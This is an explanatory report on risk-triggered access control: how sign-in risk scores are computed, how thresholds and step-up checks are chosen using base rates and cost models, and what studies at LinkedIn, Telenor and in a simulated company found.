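# Using risk scores to change access automatically: thresholds, nudges and intervention at machine speed

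## What risk-triggered access control is

Risk-triggered access control decides who may use a computer system, and what they may do in it, based on a continually updated estimate of how risky the use looks. Software assigns a risk score to an account, a session, a person or an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools and accounts to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction). When the score crosses a set threshold, the software changes what that account or agent may do. The response can range from a warning message to a full lockout, and in many systems nobody approves it beforehand. Companies use these controls mainly against stolen accounts, but online platforms, AI companies and stock exchanges use similar ones.

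The following example shows how risk-triggered access control can work on an ordinary morning. The times and the employee are invented, but the detectors, the download limit and the responses come from products Microsoft sells to companies.

- 9:00. Someone signs in to an employee's account with the right password, from a country where the employee has never worked. Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, compares the sign-in with the account's history. Microsoft lists location, device, browser and network address among the properties that can make a sign-in look unfamiliar, and this detector runs while the sign-in is still under way. It returns "medium risk", and the employer's policy responds to medium risk by asking for approval on the employee's phone.
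- 9:01. The employee, whom a caller posing as IT support has just talked into it, taps "approve". As Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* explains, passing the check clears the risk, so the software now treats the session as safe.
- 9:04. The intruder opens the company's file storage and starts downloading. Real attackers do this: Microsoft (2026) describes a group it calls Storm-2949 going after files in OneDrive and SharePoint shortly after getting into an organisation.
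- 9:05. The account makes its fifty-first download within a minute. A ready-made rule from Microsoft raises an alert at more than 50 downloads by one user in one minute, and the employer has attached an automatic action to it, an option that Microsoft's *Common Defender for Cloud Apps threat protection policies* sets out. The action is "suspend user". The intruder is out.
- 9:20. A security analyst opens the alert.

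*The SOC case files* (2025), from the security company Barracuda, describes a similar incident without the downloads. An employee of a telecommunications firm signed in at about 3:25 one afternoon. About ten minutes later, a second sign-in came from 361 km away, which implied travel at over 2,160 km per hour. It also came from a different device and from an internet address that was rare for this user and that threat records listed as possibly malicious. Barracuda's software put the chance of compromise at 99%, raised an alert, and suspended the account six minutes later. An analyst phoned the customer only after the suspension, and the customer confirmed that the attack was real.

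### Signals, score, threshold, response

Both stories have the same four parts. Signals are the raw observations, such as a new location, an unknown device or a burst of downloads. The risk score combines them into a numerical estimate of how likely the account, session, person or agent is to be compromised or to cause harm. The threshold is the score at which the system changes its response. The response is what happens to access.

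In real products, these parts are not always distinct. Microsoft's sign-in service weighs hundreds of signals but gives customers a risk level of low, medium or high instead of a numerical score. Each level covers a band of scores and is defined by Microsoft's confidence that an unauthorised party knows the user's credentials. The levels don't account for how much damage the account could do, so a trainee's account and the finance director's can both be rated "high". The download rule is cruder still, because it uses a simple count as its score and doesn't estimate risk.

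Different organisations can also control different parts. Microsoft computes the risk level, while each customer decides which level triggers which response. A mistaken lockout may therefore be caused by the vendor's score or the customer's threshold, and an outside observer can't tell which.

Responses run from gentle to drastic:

- A nudge is a prompt or warning that tries to change what a person does and leaves the choice open, such as an email telling an employee that a shared file breaks company policy.
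- A step-up check is an extra proof of identity that the system asks for only when the score is high, like the phone approval at 9:01. A forced password change is a heavier version.
- A partial restriction takes away some abilities and leaves the rest. Microsoft's *Governing connected apps* gives the example of removing an administrator's special privileges after ten failed logins.
- A suspension shuts the whole account, and anyone signed in to it at that moment is locked out immediately.
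- Containment cuts an account or device off from others to stop an attack from spreading. For a device, in the version that Microsoft sells to smaller businesses, that means blocking all incoming and outgoing communication.

Halting work in progress doesn't quite fit on this ladder, because it stops a task (an AI agent's job, or trading in a share) and may not affect the account itself.

### Proving who you are, and staying signed in

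Authentication is the step in which someone shows that an account is theirs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Glossary* defines it as proving possession and control of one or more "authenticators" bound to the account, such as a password or a phone app. This doesn't prove who the person is. The intruder had the password at 9:00 and the phone approval by 9:01, so authentication succeeded.

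Authorisation is the decision to grant access to a particular resource, such as a folder or a payment system. In older designs, software bases this decision on fixed facts about the user. Risk-triggered control adds a risk score to those facts, so an employee who is allowed to open a file at 8:59 may be refused at 9:05.

After a user signs in, the service issues a session token, a secret that keeps them signed in so they don't have to enter a password for every click. In a browser, the token is usually a cookie. NIST's *Session Management* bases the continuity of a session on possession of this secret. A plain token requires no further proof, so someone who steals it can continue the session as the user without entering a password. NIST also warns that the related access tokens, which let one application fetch data from another on a user's behalf, can stay valid long after the session has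 ended and the user has left.

Changing the password of a stolen account prevents new sign-ins with the old password, but it may not lock out an intruder who already has a working token. Microsoft's "require user to sign in again" action therefore cancels the account's session cookies and its refresh tokens (longer-lived tokens that applications exchange for new access).

### Four words for being wrong

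A score is an estimate, and it will sometimes be wrong in either direction. Suppose a company sees 10,000 sign-ins in a week, of which attackers make 20, and its system flags 80. These counts are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 64 | 9,916 | 9,980 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a harmless person, session or action that the system treats as risky; here there are 64. A false negative is a harmful one that the system lets through; here there are 4. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 16 in 80, or 20%. The system catches most attacks and flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless sign-ins, but four out of five of the sign-ins it flags are harmless because attacks are so rare.

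If a flag triggers a phone prompt, 64 people lose a few seconds each, but if it triggers a suspension, 64 people are wrongfully restricted. A wrongful restriction is a limit or lockout caused by a false positive or a system fault. Users of Microsoft Entra and the chat platform Discord have experienced both kinds.

Some of the literature swaps the terms. *Frictionless Authentication Systems* (Van hamme, Rimmer and colleagues, 2018) uses "false positive" for access granted by mistake, because a "positive" there means the user is genuine. In this report, a positive always means a flag.

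Risk signals differ widely in how often they are wrong. Microsoft always rates a leaked password as high risk, because it reports one only after matching the leaked credentials against the customer's current passwords. But it acknowledges that its detector for unusual session token behavior has a higher than normal chance of false positives at the low and medium risk levels. Barracuda's 99% is harder to judge. If the figure were well calibrated, about one in a hundred suspensions at that score would be a mistake. The customer confirmed the attack, but a single case, reported by the company that sells the product, can't show whether 99% is accurate.

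### From fixed roles to running scores

For many years, the standard way to control access was by role. An administrator put each employee in a group, and the group determined their access rights. Roles work badly when access should depend on a person's location, device or circumstances. Attribute-based access control addressed this by using rules based on facts about the user, the resource and the surroundings. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) provided the official US description of this approach. But attribute rules still return a yes or no from fixed conditions and can't account for probability.

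*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a paper by Robert McGraw of the US National Security Agency, proposes estimating the security risk of each request in real time. The estimate is a probability based on the trustworthiness of the person, the strength of the equipment and the threat level of the place. The system compares it with the level of risk that policy accepts for that piece of information. If the risk is acceptable, the policy may still require proof that the requester needs the information. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether the policy allows "operational need" to override it and, if so, whether the requester's need is great enough, perhaps by asking another person to vouch for it. The system then grants or denies access and stores the decision and the reasons for use in later decisions. NIST lists McGraw's talk on the programme of a workshop in September 2009,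 five years before the attribute guide.

The override was the model's main purpose. McGraw thought the rules of the time restricted too much information. In the paper's example, troops under heavy fire may need to receive a piece of intelligence whatever the risk of a leak. Lee, Vanickis and colleagues (2017), in *Situational Awareness based Risk-Adapatable Access Control in Enterprise Networks*, observed that most applications of the model until then had also relaxed access, and set out to use it to tighten access instead.

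The commercial systems described here mostly tighten access. They kept McGraw's estimate of risk but largely dropped the estimate of need. Entra has two risk conditions, one for the sign-in and one for the user, and neither accounts for need. An engineer who signs in from an airport to fix an outage therefore scores the same as one who signs in from there to do something that could wait. Customers can account for the harm of wrongly keeping someone out only indirectly, through where they set the threshold.

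Two other changes shaped the current idea. First, companies stopped treating everyone inside the office network as safe and began to judge each request by its user and device, an approach known as zero trust. Second, checks spread from sign-in to the whole session. Lee and colleagues trace this to a 2011 model by Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, in which a system can reconsider access while someone is using it. By 2018 several commercial sign-in products scored risk, although Van hamme and colleagues complained that they often relied on "meaningless user-defined risk thresholds". NIST, which calls ongoing checks session monitoring, currently advises services that detect possible fraud during a session to ask the user to authenticate again, end the session or alert support staff. Research has moved the same way. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in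 Mobile Environments* (Podapati, Nigam and Das, 2025) covered 41 studies of mobile sign-in, of which about three in five involved continuous authentication and a third computed risk scores in real time.

### Where such systems run

Risk-triggered access control is most developed for sign-ins to workplace accounts. Insider-risk systems apply the same chain to legitimate account holders, such as an employee on unpaid leave who suddenly starts opening company files. Online platforms score accounts for signs of spam, fraud or takeover, and limit or lock the ones that look worst. AI service providers screen users' requests, and may refuse a request or close the account behind it. Scoring AI agents is newer, and Microsoft's sign-in service now has a preview feature that reports risk detections for agents with their own identities. Stock exchanges pause trading for everyone when prices move by more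 than a set amount, regardless of who caused the move.

### Acting before anyone has looked

An automatic response can have a human in the loop, who must approve the action before it takes effect, or a human on the loop, who watches the system act and can reverse the action. McGraw's provision for someone to vouch for a requester puts a human in the loop. The Barracuda suspension had a human on the loop, and so does Microsoft's "attack disruption", which Microsoft says locks accounts during an attack "without manual intervention" and lets administrators unlock them afterwards.

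Acting before an analyst reviews the alert limits how much an intruder can take. An intruder who kept to exactly 50 downloads a minute would never trigger the rule from the opening example, and could take 300 files in the six minutes that Barracuda's software needed between alert and suspension. If the suspension had to wait an hour for an analyst, the intruder could take 3,000.

However, acting immediately means that no person has reviewed the decision, and the system makes it with the least information. Microsoft bases its risk levels on two models. One assesses the sign-in quickly from limited information while it is happening, and the other reassesses it afterward with more data and can declare it safe. Some users will therefore be blocked even though the slower model would have cleared them. Raising the threshold so that only high risk counts reduces these interruptions, but Microsoft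 warns that it may also fail to stop an attacker who is using a compromised account. Microsoft prefers to let users clear themselves with an extra check instead of blocking them. This avoids blocking most harmless users, but it is also how the intruder got past the phone prompt at 9:01.

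## How a risk score is computed

Companies that score sign-ins rarely publish how they calculate the scores, but three methods are public in enough detail to work through by hand. One compares a sign-in with the account's history, one adds up suspicious signals over several hours, and one bases the risk level on the worst behaviour alone.

### Comparing a sign-in with the account's history

Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, a team from LinkedIn and two universities, built their score on a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing this sign-in if an attacker were making it, divided by the probability of seeing it if the account's owner were. No service has enough attacks on one account to measure the top half directly, so the formula relies on assumptions. It assumes that attackers don't tailor their behaviour to the victim. In its simplest version, it also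 assumes that they turn up with the same mix of countries and browsers as everyone else. Each feature of the sign-in then needs only two frequencies:

factor = share of all sign-ins with this value ÷ share of this user's past sign-ins with this value

Suppose a sign-in comes from a country that accounts for 2% of all sign-ins but 0.1% of this user's. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a factor of 20. The browser accounts for 30% of all sign-ins and 90% of this user's, which gives a factor of one third. Multiplying the two factors gives about 6.7, so the familiar browser offsets much of the risk indicated by the country.

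The system then multiplies the result by a weight for the user, which is the account's share of all attacks divided by its share of all legitimate sign-ins. If attackers target a service's 1,000 users equally and this user makes one in every 500 sign-ins, the weight is one half and the score falls to 3.3. Someone who makes one in every 10,000 sign-ins has a weight of 10 and scores 67 for the same country and browser. People who rarely sign in therefore start with higher risk scores.

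An uncommon habit, on the other hand, lowers the user's risk score. Someone who makes 40% of their sign-ins from a country that accounts for 0.01% of all sign-ins gets a factor of 1/4,000 when signing in from there, because hardly anyone else signs in from that country.

The formula fails when a value is new for the user, because it then divides by zero. The usual fix is smoothing, which reserves some probability for values the system hasn't seen yet. If a user has signed in nine times from nine different addresses and the system allows for three unseen ones, each of the twelve addresses gets a probability of 1/12. Freeman and colleagues refined this so that a new address from a familiar internet provider gets a higher probability than one from a new country.

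An observed share of 0.1% requires at least a thousand past sign-ins, so for most people the figure in the example above could only come from smoothing. The size of the smoothing allowance is a judgement call. With a small allowance, a new country was rated only half as probable as the most common provider in the most common country, which the LinkedIn team thought far too lenient. A different allowance raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 88% at the same rate of false positives.

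The team tested the score on roughly 300,000 legitimate LinkedIn sign-ins and on known attacks from the first half of 2015, using only the internet address and the identifying text sent by the browser. With the threshold set to flag 10% of legitimate sign-ins, the best version caught 95% of an attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and 77% of the other account takeovers that LinkedIn's security staff had confirmed. A rule that flags any sign-in from a new country would have caught 7% of those takeovers, though it would have flagged only 4% of legitimate sign-ins.

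The best version adds learned weights to the simple formula and multiplies in a reputation factor for how often an address or browser belongs to an attacker. It uses weights because the features differ in usefulness and aren't independent (phone browsers tend to appear on phone networks). The reputation factor mattered most against a simulated attacker who had copied the victim's browser and country. When the researchers gave every address and browser the same reputation, detection of that attacker fell from 74% to 19%.

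Attack data had the opposite effect in a much larger test, making the score worse at telling attackers from users. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, applied the formula to 3.3 million users and 31.3 million sign-in attempts at the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor. They derived the attack data by counting how often each address and browser value occurred in failed sign-ins. Attackers tend to pick popular browsers, so honest users of those browsers scored high too. LinkedIn had its own reputation scores, which are probably a better measure than a raw count of failures.

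### Adding up signals over time

A sign-in score covers a single moment, but an attack may show up as several faint oddities spread over an afternoon. Accumulation handles this by keeping a running risk, r, between 0 and 1 for each person, device or service. In the version that Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested, a signal of weight w changes the risk as follows:

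new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Each signal has a weight w and raises the risk by that share of the gap between the current risk and 1. If the risk starts at 0, a signal with a weight of 0.5 raises it to 0.5, and a second signal with the same weight raises it to 0.75. The system raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7, provided that two distinct signals agree or one has a weight of at least 0.5, so these two signals trigger an alert.

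The risk also halves every six hours. If the second signal arrives six hours after the first, the risk from the first has fallen to 0.25, the total is 0.625, and there is no alert.

Canale tested this on a simulated company, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The company has 200 people, 343 managed devices and 35 sources of logs, which together produce about 415,000 events a day. The simulator injects 26 types of attack, such as a stolen laptop session or an insider abusing emergency privileges. It also injects harmless work that looks like an attack, such as engineers using the same emergency privileges to fix a real outage. It labels both, so every false alert has a known cause. Each main run covers 36 hours, and the detectors spend the first 12 learning what is normal.

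The set-up makes the method look better than it is, because every log is available, every device has a known owner, and the company has about 35 attacks a day, far more than a real company of that size would. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, with one log source and no list of who owns what, the tested systems found the attackers only once within a limit of ten false alerts a day.

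The weight w of a signal depends on how often its rule fires. A rule that fires ninety times a day is almost always reacting to something harmless, so one more firing is very little evidence of risk. In the version Canale recommends, w is the signal's original score divided by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times its rule fires per day. A signal with an original score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.73 if its rule fires once a day, but only 0.08 if it fires ninety times.

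The following results come from the same simulated company, with different ways of combining the signals:

| Method | Attacks found | False alerts per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the signals | 61% | 399 |
| Accumulation, mild discount for busy rules | 62% | 290 |
| Accumulation, strong discount for busy rules | 62% | 30 |
| Strongest single signal only | 16% | 0.9 |

The strong discount removed about nine in ten false alerts without reducing the number of attacks found. But an attacker can escape detection if the rule that would catch them also fires often on harmless activity. For example, one rule fires when a device runs a program that nobody in the company has run before. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, that rule lost nearly all its weight, and detection of new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%.

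A likelihood ratio learned from labelled attacks found fewer attacks than accumulation with the strong discount, 42% compared with 55% in a separate set of runs. The learned version combined alerts of many kinds and didn't compare sign-ins with a user's history, so this result doesn't show how well the LinkedIn formula works.

Some commercial products do use sums. SecureAuth's *Machine learning user risk score calculations*, last updated in 2021, describes sign-in software that adds up three scores for unusual hours, unusual days and unusual activity, caps the total at 100 and multiplies it by 0.85. Scores of 5, 5 and 10 become 17. Three scores of 100 become 85, which is "medium" because "high" starts at 90 by default. A user with the maximum score on all three measures therefore can't reach "high" without some failed sign-ins.

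### Letting the worst behaviour decide

The network security company Cloudflare gives each user the highest risk level (low, medium or high) of any risky behaviour they have triggered, according to its *Risk score*. A user with two low behaviours and one medium one is rated medium, as is a user with ten medium ones, while a single high behaviour makes the rating high. In Cloudflare's example, a user signs in from Seattle and, a few minutes later, from Sydney. This counts as "impossible travel" and moves the user straight to high.

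Every behaviour is off by default. The customer's administrator turns on the ones that should count and can change the risk level of each. When a user triggers a new behaviour, the software compares its level with the user's current level and keeps the higher one. According to Bartolomeo, Kagan and Samborski in *Stop reacting to breaches and start preventing them with User Risk Scoring*, an administrator lowers the level by investigating, clearing the incident and resetting the user by hand, which leaves the history on file.

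The levels can measure different things. Impossible travel suggests a stolen account, while visiting a website with violent content, which Cloudflare added as a behaviour in April 2026, is more often a breach of company policy. Visits count even if the company's filter blocks them, so clicking a malicious link raises an employee's level even if the page never loads. This is defensible because the click may be a sign of trouble on the device, but it means a blocked attack can produce the same level as a successful one.

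### Explaining, fooling and updating the score

The worst-behaviour rule is the easiest to explain, because an administrator can show an employee the logged event that raised the level. A likelihood ratio also splits into parts (20 for the country, one third for the browser), but each part depends on how everyone else signs in, which the employee can't check. Accumulated scores are the hardest to explain. In the example above, the later signal of 0.5 added only 0.25, and its weight depended on how often the same rule had fired elsewhere in the company.

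Attackers can evade a likelihood-ratio score by imitating the victim. In the LinkedIn tests, the score caught 99% of simulated attackers who had the password and used an address in the victim's country, but only 74% of those who had also copied the victim's browser. Browser details are easy to fake. *Risk-Based Authentication for OpenStack* (Unsel, Wiefling and colleagues, 2023) describes a free implementation of the LinkedIn formula for cloud software. The implementation includes a feature that is harder to copy, the time a message takes to travel from the server to the user's browser and back. An attacker can route traffic through the victim's city, but the extra distance still adds delay.

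The simplest way to evade a score that accumulates signals is to act slowly. An intruder who triggers one signal of 0.5 every six hours never gets above a risk of 0.67, just short of the alert level. A longer memory would catch this intruder, but it also collects more harmless noise. When Canale lengthened the half-life from one hour to 24, false alerts rose from about 10 a day to 120. The study recommends a separate detector for slow attacks. The worst-behaviour rule is even easier to evade, because an intruder who knows which behaviours count as "high" can do any number of "medium" things without raising their risk level.

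The methods also differ in how they change over time. A likelihood ratio updates automatically because each successful sign-in is added to the user's history, so a new phone soon stops looking strange. But an intruder's successful sign-ins are added too. If the sign-in service in the opening example worked this way, the phone approval at 9:01 would make the intruder's country look a little more normal the next time. Deleting old history to protect privacy can also lead to more identity checks for legitimate users. At Telenor, with less than six months of history and a threshold strict enough to stop 99% of well-informed attackers, even daily users had to prove their identity at almost every sign-in.

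Accumulation coped well with ordinary change in the simulated company, where a product launch, a reorganisation and a holiday together raised false alerts only from 30 to 35 a day. It did much worse with new kinds of attack. A version with carefully tuned rules found 90% of the attack types that existed when its rules were written, but only 22% of those that Canale added later. The worst-behaviour rule doesn't learn, so it doesn't drift, but it also doesn't adapt to changes in the company unless an administrator updates it.

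### People the score misreads

A new user has no history to compare with. The LinkedIn team left such accounts out of its test because the model isn't designed to protect them. SecureAuth warns customers that new users will score higher and face more identity checks for two to three weeks.

Many people never sign in often enough to leave this stage. Wiefling and colleagues found that a service strict enough to stop 99.5% of well-informed attackers needed about eight past sign-ins before it could ask the typical user for extra proof less than half the time. The median Telenor user signed in only twice during the study, which lasted about a year. At a slightly looser setting, daily users had to give extra proof at every fourth sign-in, and people who signed in weekly or less often had to give it almost every time. People who sign in rarely are asked more often partly because of the weight the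 formula gives them, and partly because they are more likely to have a new browser version, device or address after a long gap.

Shared devices cause errors in both directions. If two colleagues use the same computer, one who knows the other's password will sign in from the expected address and browser, and the score will stay low. Accumulation can make a score too high, because it attributes activity on a device to the registered owner even when someone else has borrowed it. Leaving out ownership doesn't solve this. When Canale removed the list of devices and owners, false alerts rose by 64%, because the evidence about one person was split between an account and a device, and both set off alerts.

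Some people's normal work also looks like an attack. An engineer on call at 3 a.m. uses powerful tools at an odd hour. A security researcher visits malicious websites on purpose, and a worst-behaviour rule will keep the researcher at whatever risk level the company assigns to such visits. In one of the simulated runs, about half of false alerts involved harmless work of this kind. Information about jobs helps a little. A set of tuned rules produced 67 false alerts a day with the on-call schedule and 76 without it.

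### A ranking is not a probability

A risk score is calibrated if its values match how often harm occurs, so that about 80% of the cases scored 0.8 turn out to be harmful. An uncalibrated score can still be good at ranking risky cases above safe ones, but its values can't be read as probabilities.

A sign-in can have a high likelihood ratio and still be almost certainly harmless. The score of 6.7 in the example above (before the weight for the user) means that the sign-in is nearly seven times as probable if it comes from an attacker as if it comes from the owner. At the company from the previous section, where attackers make 20 in every 10,000 sign-ins, that score raises the chance of an attack only from 0.2% to about 1.3%, even if the score is exactly right. Freeman and colleagues leave the overall attack rate out of their formula because moving the threshold can make up for it. This works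 for ranking sign-ins, but it means that the score should not be read as a probability.

A risk of 0.75 in the accumulation method isn't a probability either, though it looks more like one. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the risk score and what actually happened (1 for an attack, 0 for a false alert). A perfect Brier score is 0, and giving every alert a risk of 0.5 results in 0.25. Accumulation with the strong discount scored 0.24. A more elaborate version, which also spreads risk between linked accounts and devices, scored 0.10. Even that result comes from a company with dozens of attacks a day, and the same risk scores would overstate the danger at a company with fewer.

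Calibration can also fail while the ranking stays excellent. In another of the study's tests, a malware detector trained on three months of real Windows files still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly over the next eleven months. But in one of those months, a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% of them. A system that blocked files automatically at that threshold would have blocked about six times as many harmless files as planned that month, and checking only the ranking wouldn't have revealed the problem.

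Scores can also change with the length of a user's history. At Telenor, scores fell as history grew, for both legitimate users and attackers, so the same score meant something different for a new user than for one with a long history.

### Scoring employees for "human risk"

Some employers also give each employee a general risk score, based on training results and on simulated phishing (fake scam emails that the employer sends as a test). There are several reasons to doubt that a high score predicts real break-ins.

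Employees get few test emails, so a click is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose a careful employee clicks on 10% of test emails and a careless one on 20%, and each gets four a year. The careful employee has a 34% chance of clicking at least once, and the careless one 59%. A click during the year is therefore only 1.7 times as probable for the careless employee, compared with the factor of 20 for an unusual country. The result also depends on how convincing the emails were.

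Differences between jobs also make scores harder to interpret. A clerk who pays invoices probably receives more real scam emails than a laboratory technician, and can do more damage with one mistake. If high scorers suffer more break-ins, the cause may be the number of scam emails they receive rather than carelessness. If a vendor reports that high scorers click on more test emails, the finding is nearly circular, because those clicks went into the score.

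Convincing evidence for human risk scores would come from independent researchers who score employees, count real compromises over the following year, and compare people in similar jobs. The LinkedIn, Telenor and simulated-company studies scored sign-ins and system activity, not training results or phishing tests, so their detection rates don't support human risk scores. Without such evidence, an employer who cuts someone's access because of a human risk score is restricting them for how they did on a test.

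## Where to set the threshold

Attackers control very few accounts at any one time, which makes it hard to choose a good threshold. Suppose a company has 10,000 accounts and an attacker controls one of them. A detector that catches 99% of compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 100 innocent accounts for each compromised one. A stricter detector that catches only 80% but wrongly flags just 0.01% will flag about one innocent account for each compromised one.

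| | Sensitive detector | Strict detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised accounts caught | 99% | 80% |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 1% | 0.01% |
| Wrong flags per day | 100 | 1 |
| Compromises missed per year | about 4 | 73 |
| Wrong flags per employee | 3 to 4 a year | one every 27 years |

The following formula explains the difference:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of compromised accounts flagged ÷ share of innocent accounts flagged)

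Before any flag, the odds that a given account is compromised are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the sensitive detector multiplies those odds by 99, to about 1 to 100. A flag from the strict detector multiplies them by 8,000, to about 4 to 5. Most of the room for improvement is in the false-positive rate. If the strict detector caught every attack, the odds that an account it flags is compromised would rise by a quarter, while halving its false-positive rate would double them.

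Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be. The data-mining detectors of Axelsson's day never got below one false alarm per thousand harmless events, which would still mean ten wrong flags a day at the company above.

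Real base rates can be much lower than one in 10,000. At Telenor, Wiefling and colleagues counted 87 takeovers that the company's security team had identified among 12.5 million successful sign-ins, or about one in 144,000. The team probably missed some, but at the recorded rate, even the strict detector would wrongly flag about 18 sign-ins for each takeover it caught.

Precision is higher where threats are more common. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a detector that searches security incidents for threats. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80% correct. It raised alerts in 15% of the incidents it investigated, so if those grades are typical, it found a real threat in roughly one incident in eight. *ADR* (2026) describes a detector that watches AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34% of the sessions it sent them to be real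 threats and 49% false positives. The remaining 17% were real attack techniques used without malicious intent, mostly by the company's own security testers.

### What each mistake costs

Low precision doesn't settle where the threshold should be, because a wrong flag may cost very little. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls the account, L the loss if the system lets a compromised account through, and B the cost of wrongly blocking an innocent one. Allowing access costs p × L on average, and blocking costs (1 − p) × B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when:

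p ÷ (1 − p) > B ÷ L

Suppose a missed compromise costs $50,000 (L) and a wrongful block costs $50 (B). The ratio B ÷ L is then 0.001, so blocking is cheaper once p exceeds about 0.1%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same rule to security alerts, in the equivalent form p > B ÷ (B + L). There it replaces fixed thresholds such as 50%, which is right only if both mistakes cost the same.

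At these costs, the sensitive detector is the better choice, even though 99% of its flags are wrong. The attacks it misses cost $500 a day on average and its 100 wrongful blocks cost $5,000, for a total of $5,500. The strict detector's single wrongful block costs only $50, but its missed attacks cost $10,000, for a total of $10,050. If a wrongful block cost $500, perhaps because the person loses a day's work, the strict detector would be the better choice. It would cost $10,500 a day, while the sensitive one would cost $50,500, slightly more than having no detector at all. The two detectors cost the same when a wrongful block costs about $96.

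The loss also differs between accounts. If a compromise costs $5,000 for a trainee's account and $500,000 for a finance administrator's, blocking becomes worthwhile at a 1% probability of compromise for the trainee and 0.01% for the administrator. *FraudFox* (2026) applies this idea to online orders. The more an order is worth, the lower the probability of fraud at which a person should investigate it, and the boundary between accepting and investigating is a hyperbola. Microsoft's risk levels don't account for potential damage, so a customer who wants to do so has to set different thresholds for different accounts.

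### Adding a check between allowing and blocking

A step-up check gives the system a third option. Suppose the check costs a genuine user $1 of time and stops 90% of impostors. Compared with allowing access, it prevents $45,000 of the $50,000 loss, so it is worth using when p ÷ (1 − p) exceeds 1 ÷ 45,000, or when p is above about 0.002%. Blocking costs each genuine user $49 more than the check and prevents the remaining $5,000 of loss, so it is better than the check when p ÷ (1 − p) exceeds 49 ÷ 5,000, or when p is above about 1%.

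| Probability that the account is compromised | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.002% | Allow |
| 0.002% to 1% | Check |
| Above 1% | Block |

Without the check, blocking would become worthwhile at a risk of 0.1%. The check therefore spares people with a risk between 0.1% and 1% from being blocked, but it also interrupts many people whom the system would otherwise have let straight in.

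When to block depends heavily on how well the check stops impostors. If it stopped 99% of them, blocking would be worthwhile only above a risk of about 9%, but if it stopped half, blocking would be worthwhile above 0.2%. The risk above which the check itself is worthwhile hardly changes, staying between 0.002% and 0.004%.

The right score threshold depends on the base rate. The LinkedIn formula produces a likelihood ratio, which the odds formula above can convert into the odds of compromise. Given the costs above, the company where one account in 10,000 is compromised should block sign-ins that score about 98 or higher and check those that score at least 0.22. A sign-in that looks no riskier than average scores 1, so the company should check most people. At Telenor's recorded rate, the same costs put the thresholds at about 1,400 for blocking and 3.2 for checking. An operator who copies another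 service's threshold can be wrong by a factor of 14, even if the two services face identical costs.

These calculations assume that p is a true probability, which most risk scores are not. They also assume that a block prevents the whole loss, although an intruder may do damage before the system reacts. Finally, they assume that genuine users always pass the check. If 5% of genuine users fail and the system blocks them, the average cost of a check to a genuine user rises from $1 to $3.50, and the check becomes worthwhile only when p reaches about 0.008%.

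Khadka and Das (2026), in *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication*, include failed checks in a model with the same three actions, which they call accept, challenge and reject. If c is the cost of a check and ρ is the probability that it succeeds, the expected costs are:

- Accept: p × L
- Reject: (1 − p) × B
- Challenge: c + p × (1 − ρ) × L + (1 − p) × (1 − ρ) × B

The system chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. With the costs above and a ρ of 0.9, it checks users when the probability that they are impostors is above about 0.013% and blocks them when it is above about 0.9%. The threshold for checks is six times higher than before because ρ now applies to both impostors and genuine users, so a check that stops 90% of impostors also wrongly fails 10% of genuine users.

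The model's use of one success rate, ρ, for both account owners and impostors is a weakness. A phone approval may let nearly every owner through and still fail to stop an impostor who talks the owner into tapping "approve". A stricter check will often stop more impostors and more owners, but in this formula a higher ρ means fewer errors of both kinds. Separate rates for owners and impostors would fix this.

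The model also adds a penalty for the personal data that a check exposes, and gives extra weight to the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The extra weight suits a bank that would accept slightly higher average costs to avoid a small chance of a catastrophic loss. Khadka and Das haven't tested the model on data, and they acknowledge that the costs may be hard to estimate.

### Thresholds on real sign-ins

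A tiny change to a threshold can have a large effect when applied to real sign-ins. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, recorded 9,555 sign-ins by 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students, between August 2018 and June 2020. They replayed the sign-ins in order, scored each one using only the history available at that moment, and counted how often a given threshold would have triggered an extra check. They had no real attacks to test against, so they simulated attackers who already had the password. The best-informed attacker, called "targeted", also knew the victim's location and browser.

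The researchers compared the LinkedIn formula with a simpler score based on OpenAM, a free sign-in program. The simple score is the share of features that exactly match something in the user's history. When it used three features (internet address, location and browser), a tiny change in the threshold cut detection of targeted attackers from 98% to 75% and reduced the typical user's checks from seven in 12 sign-ins to one. An administrator couldn't choose anything in between, because three yes-or-no matches produce only four possible scores. The simple score had the same problem at Telenor, where a similar change cut detection of attackers in the victim's country from 96% to 53%, while the LinkedIn formula's detection rate barely changed.

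The LinkedIn formula gave administrators of the e-learning site a more gradual choice:

| Targeted attackers detected | Checks in 12 sign-ins, typical user |
| --- | --- |
| 99.92% | 5 |
| 99.47% | 2 |
| 99.00% | 1 |
| Below 97.99% | 0 |

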